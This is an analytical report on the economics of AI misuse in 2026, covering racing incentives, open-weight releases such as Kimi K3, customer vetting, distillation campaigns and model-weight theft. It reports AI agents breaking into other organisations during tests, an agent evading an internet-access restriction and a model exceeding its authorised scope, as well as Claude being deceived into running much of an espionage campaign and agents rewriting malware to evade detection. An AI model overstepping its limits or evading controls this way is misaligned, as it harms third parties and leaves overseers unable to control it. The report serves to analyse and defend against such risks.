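In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But lower safety also makes disaster slightly more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*, so it loses ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, they don't cut safety at all.

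The next table applies the model's formulas with µ set to 1. The last column shows what happens when every team knows every team's capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in all these cases. When capabilities are public, the leader knows how close the second team is, and a narrow lead pushes it to cut back on safety to stay ahead. Frontier developers publish benchmark scores with every release, so their situation partly resembles the last column. But more competitors don't always make things worse. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and if capability matters enough, extra teams make it less likely that a weak one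 wins.

The model is about accidents caused by the winner, so it applies to misuse only indirectly. It understates the problem of misuse because its teams cut corners even though they treat a disaster as a total loss, whereas a developer whose customer commits a crime may bear only a small part of the damage. But it overstates the pressure to cut safety in today's market, because it has a single prize for the first to finish, and a developer that releases a model a month late still has customers. If being first matters less, or skill matters much more than haste, then under the same formulas nobody cuts safety. Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate µ or *e* for any real industry, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

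### What developers gave up in 2026

The clearest sign of competitive pressure in 2026 was a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on what protection its models need. In earlier versions, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition closely matches the racing model, in which a narrow lead makes a team cut safety.

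There is a decent argument for the change. If a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones will take the lead, and customers who want a capable model will buy it from them. But every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. A pledge that depends on what rivals do is also much harder for outsiders to enforce, because the company itself judges how large its lead is.

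A few months later, both leading American developers did stop some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Its *Path to Astra* records that the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

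OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a flagship release while it was competing for customers and investors. These decisions contradict the prediction, based on the prisoner's dilemma, that no developer would ever slow down under competition.

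However, the August and September pauses followed accidents, which give a developer a much stronger incentive to pause than a customer's crime does. When OpenAI's own agents break into another company, OpenAI can't blame a user, and there is little doubt that its model was responsible. Business customers will also avoid a model that exceeds its instructions, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected OpenAI's sales as well as the public. To paying customers, a model that helps a criminal as instructed has no such defect.

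The pauses also did fairly little harm to either company's business. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in August, so neither gave the other much of a head start, and both kept selling their existing models. By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. The pauses show that developers will accept a delay of weeks when the danger is visible and they would be blamed for it, but there is no comparable test of what they would do about a danger to strangers that might take a year to fix.

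OpenAI's decision to reserve GPT-6 Cyber for approved security customers is more relevant here, because it concerns misuse and costs the company sales. But GPT-6 Cyber is a separate product for a specialised market, so OpenAI can restrict it without turning away ordinary subscribers.

Staff may also help restrain the industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July, was signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). Employees of several competitors can ask all of them to slow down at once, without asking any one company to fall behind the others.

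### When the model is free

A developer that releases a model's weights openly is the extreme case of a willing supplier. It charges nothing, does not screen who downloads the weights, and cannot recall them, so *p* in the formula is close to 1.

Running such a model still takes hardware. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers and take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* points out that the model is far too large for an ordinary PC and needs a powerful server with several graphics processors. That excludes many amateurs, but not a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded gang. People without such hardware can rent the model from a cloud company that hosts it. These companies can screen their customers, but each new host is another supplier that might fail to do so.

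Smaller open models can be very cheap to use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 at list prices with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same amount of text cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a leading open model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

#### Why companies give models away

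Training a model like Kimi K3 costs a great deal, but for a young company without a famous name, free copies work as advertising. This partly explains why Moonshot gives its models away. *Kimi's Tightrope*, by Graham and Xu, reports that the first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company released the weights of later ones. Programmers in the United States gradually found those models cheap and useful, and K3 reached the front page of the *New York Times*.

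Moonshot also lacked the computing power to meet demand for K3, and it stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that releasing the weights lets the model spread on other companies' machines. The release also reaches customers who would never send confidential data to a Chinese company but are willing to run a Chinese model on their own servers.

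The release can even bring in some revenue. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* explains that a company that sells access to language models and has a yearly revenue above $20 million must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. In principle, Moonshot could use these agreements to require large hosts to screen their customers. The licence can't provide a similar safeguard for private copies, because someone planning a serious crime is unlikely to worry about breaching it.

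None of these motives gives the developer a reason to keep a dangerous user away. A company that hosts its model can see the user's account and may later have to explain why it ignored warning signs. The developer of an open-weight model has no record of what an attacker asked, so investigators may never learn which model helped, and the developer probably bears a smaller share of the harm. However, releasing the weights is a single, very public decision, so staff, journalists and governments can argue about it beforehand.

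#### What defenders and researchers gain

Open weights have real benefits, including some for safety. AISI lists private hosting that sends no data back to the provider, the freedom to adapt a model to a specific task, and a version that the provider can't change or withdraw. A hospital or a power company can use an open model to search its own software for flaws without showing it to anyone. Some safety research, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team, needs direct access to the weights. Open models also limit dependence on a few large companies.

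In July 2026 dozens of technology companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which claimed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei, who did not sign, thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute. The case for openness is stronger in computer security, since a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it within days. But many organisations are slow to install repairs, and attackers can exploit the flaw in their systems until they do.

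#### How long the head start lasts

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models. In July, AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats the seven-month gap as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

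The measurement may slightly overstate the hosted models' lead, since AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open ones. It covers only computer attacks, so it doesn't show how far open models lag in biology. AISI also warns that the measurement is not a prediction of whether open models will repeat the large jumps that hosted models made in April 2026.

The lag between hosted and open models largely determines how much a careful developer of hosted models can achieve alone. The developer's safeguards protect the public from abilities that no open model has yet. Once an open model catches up, an attacker with enough computing power can bypass every hosted safeguard by downloading it. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. The safeguards would then have given defenders a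 few months to find and repair flaws, which is valuable if they use the time, but wouldn't keep the capability from attackers permanently.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Around the same time, reports appeared that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

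The technology industry mostly took the other side. K3's arrival triggered the open letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, an effort led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. PPC Land counts 77 organisations among the signatories. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run these models, so it gains when more people download them. It is more surprising that Google and OpenAI signed, because both earn money from hosted models that compete with free ones. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

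Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never called for one. He described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good, and argued that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He is right, because a ban on business use would remove honest customers and leave the dangerous ones, much as a high price does. He proposed compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and accepted that they would work only if they also covered China.

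OpenAI's position shows how mixed a company's interests can be. Shortly before OpenAI signed the letter, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism" (quoted by Krywko).

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, while the argument was still going on, and no later restriction could recall the copies. In the joint British and American evaluation, K3 had fallen well short of the frontier. In tests of whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, K3 never achieved full control, while the best models did so 20 times on average. The release did less damage than people had feared, mainly because K3 wasn't capable enough.

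The American measures that followed did not stop Moonshot from releasing a stronger model. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that on 19 October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI technology. This was separate from the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available for download.

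The new model was far better at hacking. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that it scored 74.7% on the same browser test, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI and CAISI had measured K3 at 32% in July. The two sets of results may not be strictly comparable, but differences in testing are unlikely to explain a gain this large in about three months.

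Moonshot says it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of how often a model can exploit real software flaws. The earlier K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material included solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%.

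Nobody outside the company has checked these figures. If they are accurate, Moonshot gave up some capability to reduce misuse, under pressure from Washington but apparently without a legal obligation. The loss was small compared with the improvement, since the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Moonshot also reported that V4.1-Flash, an open model from its competitor DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test, so a user who wanted a model better at hacking than the one Moonshot was willing to release could download DeepSeek's instead.

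## Screening customers and detecting misuse

A company that sells hosted access can screen its customers, as banks do. Banks must by law verify who a customer is and what an account is for (a know-your-customer check) and report transactions that look like money laundering. AI companies have built many of the same controls, mostly without a law that requires them.

### From sign-up to shared warnings

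At sign-up, a provider can ask for a payment card and refuse customers from certain countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company doesn't sell Claude in China, for national security reasons. These checks cost little, and mostly inconvenience honest people who live in an excluded country or have no card. They do little to stop a determined attacker, who can buy access from businesses that open accounts in bulk under false names.

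Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company can demand an identity check when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts costs little and spares most users from handing over documents. Some of those asked, such as a dissident or a journalist protecting a source, may have good reasons to refuse. Identity checks also can't establish what a user intends, and a thief can use someone else's account. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, used one stolen access key for about three weeks to attack several organisations. A check on the key's rightful owner would presumably have found nothing wrong.

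A provider can also keep sensitive uses out of its ordinary product. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company told the news site Axios that it was being deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 would also turn away some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). The seller loses some business as a result, and the honest users most affected are security staff and biologists, who include the people best placed to defend everyone else.

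Most of these limits rely on filters that automatically scan requests and answers. Running them costs money, as Amodei's estimate for Anthropic showed, but a harder problem is that the same text can be used for good or harm. In two cases that Anthropic describes, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to design or modify toxins. The company's biology filter, which was designed to keep novices from acquiring known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, let most of the work through. Some toxins also become medicines, as botulinum toxin did, and Anthropic concluded that a filter alone can't stop the harmful uses in such fields while allowing the beneficial ones.

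Monitoring tracks an account's activity over days or weeks, which can reveal misuse that no single exchange would. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and these talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so detecting the fraud required information from outside the conversation.

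To monitor use, however, a provider has to keep records, which burdens customers with secrets to protect, such as hospitals and law firms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default retention period of 30 days for the company's Mythos models. Anthropic is also preparing a system that runs the checks on data stored with the customer. Until that system is ready, some approved security customers who already had a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic may keep that agreement.

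A provider that finds misuse can close the account. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified them. But a professional offender can open another account. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Many were virologists, some with links to military institutions. The platform's operator regained access within days. Bans can also be wrongful, and cut an honest business off from software it depends on.

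Anthropic did not claim that these scientists intended harm. But the platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. This is a good reason for providers to warn each other, and Anthropic shared its findings with the other affected companies and with governments. Such warnings cost little money, though lawyers may worry about privacy and competition law. They could also harm honest customers, because one company's mistaken suspicion might lead every provider to close a person's accounts.

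### Ten million accounts and a hundred attackers

Attackers are rare, which weakens all of these controls. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and its screen catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The screen catches 95 malicious accounts and misses 5, but it also flags about 100,000 legitimate ones, so only about one flagged account in 1,050 belongs to an attacker. If a human review costs $50, reviewing every flagged account costs about $5 million, or about $53,000 for each attacker caught.

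Five million dollars is 50 cents per account, which a large developer could easily afford. Finding good reviewers may be harder. If $50 pays for an hour's work, the reviews would occupy about 55 people for a year, and each would see an attacker roughly every seven months. Reviewers who almost never find anything tend to stop looking closely. If they wrongly cleared one attacker in ten, nine or ten more would get through, and if they wrongly banned 1% of the honest customers they reviewed, about 1,000 people would lose their accounts. Repeating the screen every month would multiply the cost by twelve.

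A seller that cares only about money compares the $53,000 review cost with what it would lose because of an attacker. If the average malicious account would do $1 million of harm, the seller pays for the reviews only if it expects to bear more than about 5% of that harm. For the public, the reviews would be worth paying for even at almost twenty times the price.

Attackers who get caught can also try again. If every new account had an independent 5% chance of getting past screening, someone who opened fourteen would have about an even chance of getting at least one through. Providers such as Anthropic reduce these odds by linking accounts that share payment details or network addresses.

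The provider could make the screen less sensitive, so that it flags fewer honest people but misses more attackers. Or it could screen a smaller group by removing the dangerous capability from the ordinary product and offering it only to people who apply. Suppose 50,000 of the 10 million account holders apply, including 80 of the 100 attackers. The table compares the three approaches, using hypothetical numbers and assuming each review costs $50.

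| Who is screened | Catches | Wrongly flags | Honest accounts flagged | Attackers flagged | Attackers missed | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 95% | 1% | about 100,000 | 95 | 5 | $5 million |
| Everyone, with a less sensitive screen | 80% | 0.1% | about 10,000 | 80 | 20 | $500,000 |
| 50,000 applicants | 95% | 1% | about 500 | 76 | 4 | $29,000 |

Among the applicants, more than one in eight flagged accounts belongs to an attacker, so a reviewer has good reason to examine each one carefully. The provider could spend $500 on each review instead of $50 and still spend less than $300,000 in total. The other 20 attackers never apply and can use only the restricted product. The protection then depends on how well that product withholds the capability, because an attacker who can trick it into helping has no need to apply.

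### Selling only to vetted customers

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their most advanced hacking capabilities in roughly this way. Anthropic began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also took part.

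By June these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, which each had to meet its security requirements (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). Security professionals can now also apply to the company's Cyber Verification Program, which in October replaced its single level of access with three tiers (Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*). Life scientists have a separate programme.

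OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof of who they are, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak Access. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, makes several general models less likely to refuse defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that carry out authorised attacks on computer systems to test their security. It includes specialised models and a more permissive GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval.

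#### Who gets in

The seller decides who gets access. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access, and approved customers may not resell it. The US government has sometimes influenced access too. Export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 temporarily in 2026, and it restored access to a set of American organisations after the government approved.

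Large organisations can get access to Daybreak more easily than individuals. A person who applies for Daybreak Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red at all. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI tells rejected applicants that its support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some people's access and made them apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

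Vetting can be quick. A security researcher writing in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) recalled that Claude blocked their work one morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. This speed is convenient for honest researchers, but it may also help a patient attacker, because a few hours leave little time to investigate a well-prepared false identity.

A developer that vets an organisation hasn't vetted everyone who can use its account. If 200 organisations each let 50 employees use a restricted model, 10,000 people have access, and the developer has probably met very few of them. Outsiders can also get access without authorisation, as happened with Mythos.

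#### Why a seller may like the arrangement

Vetted access can be profitable for a developer because it lets the company sell a model that it would otherwise have to weaken or keep to itself. A thorough check costing $15,000 makes no sense for a customer who brings in $20,000 once, but it is a small expense for a bank or a software company that might spend millions over several years. Customers also have a reason to accept the vetting, since the product is more useful to them when it refuses fewer of their requests.

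Scarcity also helps the developers commercially. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and pointed out that selective access lets both developers make money from these models while they consider going public. Anthropic hasn't used this demand to charge more for Mythos than for Fable, but it may still gain, because a security company that builds its products on a restricted model will find it hard to switch suppliers.

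Commercial interest supports caution here, but only to a degree. The seller earns more when it approves more customers, and it judges their applications itself. It also has an incentive to favour big customers over the small charity or local water company that may need help most. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes plans to reach such defenders by putting the model inside security tools that hospitals and utilities already use, so they don't have to apply for direct access.

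Vetted access works best where developers can identify the honest users in advance. Companies that defend computer networks, for example, have names, clients and track records that a developer can check. General programming help is also quite useful to attackers, but the customers who want it are far more numerous and varied, and no developer could vet them all this way without giving up most of its market.

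### How Anthropic caught GTG-1002

The best-documented failure of ordinary screening is the espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, investigated, and found that someone was using Claude to spy on other organisations. Its report that November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

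The attackers had pretended to be a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The deception worked, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

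Claude's training and filters failed because the attackers' requests resembled the honest work of security firms, which attack their clients' networks with permission. Monitoring detected the attack only after it had begun, so Anthropic limited the damage but did not prevent it. Monitoring can't be expected to do much more, because it relies on patterns that appear only once misuse is under way.

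Both developers now require proof of identity for this kind of work on their strongest models. That requirement would have made the false story harder to sustain, but an intelligence service can still set up a front company or steal an account from a real security firm.

A delay in detecting misuse matters more as attacks get faster. In one of the break-ins by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that takes a day to notice such an attack can help the victim clean up and perhaps help the police, but by then the data has been stolen. The same delay would be far less serious for a biological weapon, because laboratory work takes months and gives investigators more time.

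Anthropic disclosed many more cases in September 2026. Russian spies had used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software recognised their malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the programs until the software no longer recognised them. The company found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. It also found that a researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu had used only its weakest models, because its filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that its models had given the researcher mostly clerical help.

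That is encouraging evidence for strong safeguards, though it comes from the company that sells them. It is also incomplete, because a developer cannot count the attackers it missed. Without that number, nobody can calculate the catch rate assumed for the hypothetical screen above. An absence of known misuse on Fable could mean that the safeguards deter attackers, or that the remaining attackers are better at hiding. Anthropic observed that some offenders deliberately moved to models with weaker safeguards, which makes deterrence the more likely explanation, at least for those offenders.

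### Copying a model through its own front door

Some customers misuse a model to copy it by distillation. Developers can legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid customers to copy their models without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had produced over 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It watched MiniMax's campaign as it happened. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

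OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to Congress that month. Seven months later, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did the same in a joint advisory of 8 September, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that the agencies counted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, and that the targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

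Anthropic's September figures were much larger than those in its first report. The company attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, peaking at nearly 3 million in a day. When Anthropic banned one group of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

#### Resold access

The copiers usually buy access to Anthropic's models through resellers, which run large networks of accounts and sell to people Anthropic would turn away. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

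Spreading misuse over many accounts makes each account look harmless. Anthropic reports that Moonshot used 5,380 accounts to pass almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude in ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which is what an ordinary user might send. A per-account limit low enough to stop this would also have stopped many honest customers, so Anthropic looks for signs that accounts are linked and tries to identify the organisation behind them.

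Resale undermines know-your-customer checks because the provider checks the reseller, not the person using the model. The customers in the Moonshot case mistakenly thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, and Anthropic says their requests included sensitive company data and surveillance footage.

#### Where the seller's interest and the public's agree

A developer has much stronger commercial reasons to stop copying than to stop most other misuse. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had produced 1,000 tokens of output, at the $20 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5, the campaign would have brought in about $3 million, not counting charges for input. Some accounts in such campaigns also pay with stolen cards. Meanwhile, Anthropic risks losing customers to Alibaba, which charges less than a quarter as much for its Qwen4-Max model. In the formula for serving a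 doubtful customer, the seller's share of the harm is therefore large, so even a selfish developer wants to refuse.

Developers give the public some protection when they protect their trade secrets. Dating-app fraudsters, virologists in unsupported countries and rival developers all used resellers to reach Claude, so a developer that shuts down a reseller to stop rivals also cuts off the fraudsters and virologists. Anthropic reports from its own research that a copy can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, which makes Meserole's warning about openly released copies more serious.

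But a developer's interests differ from the public's. A developer also wants to stop people from copying harmless abilities, although the public may benefit when competition makes those abilities cheaper. Some countermeasures also make the product worse for honest users. Claude now shows customers only a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful than the full version to copiers, but also to researchers studying how the model reached an answer. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters had most often exploited the programmes meant for these groups.

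#### How much do the copiers gain?

The American agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, was slightly more careful in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports him saying that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation against Moonshot.

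The number of exchanges can't settle the dispute. A few billion copied tokens can matter even though developers train frontier models on trillions, because copiers use them late in training, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model how to reason through a problem or use software tools. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. But it has not shown how good those companies' models would have been without the copying, and the dispute depends on that. Anthropic also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and used the campaigns in its February report to argue for them, since Chinese progress is weaker evidence that the restrictions have failed if much of it came from copying.

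AI companies have a strong commercial motive to stop distillation attacks, but the attacks continue. The number of exchanges Anthropic detected rose about tenfold between its two reports, although better detection may explain part of the increase. The American government promised in April to help, but Uren (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026) doubted that its plan would frighten Chinese developers.

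Safeguards clearly worked in one case. Researchers at Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. They switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Copiers are also easier to detect than most attackers, because they need a very large number of answers and leave a trail across thousands of accounts. Someone planning a single computer attack might need one account for one day. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, and a customer's bill of that size wouldn't stand out to a developer with millions of customers.

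## Theft of model weights

Someone who has stolen a model's weights doesn't need an account, so the developer's screening, monitoring and bans no longer affect them.

### What a thief gains and still needs

A thief may also be able to remove a model's trained safeguards cheaply. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI, described one case in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. His research group had removed the safeguards from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for a few hundred dollars. Removing them from a much larger model would presumably cost more, but still far less than training one.

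The thief also avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief's main expense is the computing needed to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for the models of the time, or under $5,000 for a billion. The thief must also know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief who has the weights might be able to infer it.

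Many of the people who might want to do harm lack the hardware and skill to run a stolen frontier model. It needs a powerful server, as Kimi K3 does, and a cloud company that rents one to a thief might notice what the thief is running. The thief would also need engineers who can get an unfamiliar model working without the developer's software. An intelligence service has all this, and a rich criminal gang could probably buy it, but a lone fanatic would struggle.

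The fanatic could still benefit if the thief posted the weights online. The model would then be open-weight, even though its developer had not decided to release it.

A stolen copy also loses its advantage as open-weight models catch up. If they stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, a thief who wants to attack computers gains only that much time over someone who waits for a free model of similar strength.

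### Why the owner may lose less than everyone else

A developer whose model weights have been stolen still has its own copy. It can keep selling access to the model and may not know about the theft. Its losses depend almost entirely on what the thief does next.

A rival that steals the weights can sell the same abilities at a lower price and take the developer's customers. This could ruin the developer, but the customers who switch would save money, so the developer's loss might be greater than the public's.

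An extortion gang that uses stolen weights to attack hospitals takes no customers from the developer. The attacks hurt the developer only if people learn that the gang used its model, and they may never find out, because the only records of the gang's requests are on the gang's computers. The developer's loss could therefore be a small fraction of the public's.

Commercially, AI developers mainly fear that competitors will steal their model weights. That fear still helps the public, because defences that keep out a rival's spies will usually keep out an extortion gang too.

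Weights can be dangerous even when they have little commercial value, and developers then have less financial reason to protect them. Once a developer has replaced a model with a better one, it loses few sales if the old one is stolen, though the old model may still be good enough for an attacker. A research version without safeguards may never earn revenue, but it would be easier for an attacker to misuse than the version on sale.

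Distillation may also weaken a developer's commercial reason to pay for better security, because rivals who can copy much of a model's capability through ordinary customer accounts gain less by stealing its weights. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published in November, found that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities they extracted from American models. The committee wants to reduce American dependence on Chinese models, so it isn't a neutral judge of their originality.

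Developers have other reasons to prevent theft. After a publicised break-in, customers would ask whether the thieves had also taken their data, and government buyers would be especially hard to reassure. Victims of an attack that used the stolen weights might sue the developer. All of this raises the developer's share of the loss, but mostly when the theft becomes public.

### How much a company would spend on security

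*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a company should spend on protecting information to minimise its own costs. In the model, *t* is the probability of an attack, *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security, and λ is the company's loss from a successful attack. Without further spending, the company's expected loss is therefore *v* × *t* × λ.

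The company can spend an amount *z* to reduce the probability that an attack succeeds from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). It chooses *z* to make this as large as possible:

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *t* × λ − *z*

The first part is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and the second is the cost of that spending. Each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, so the company should stop when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of formulas for *S*, this point always comes before spending reaches 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss. In many cases it comes much earlier.

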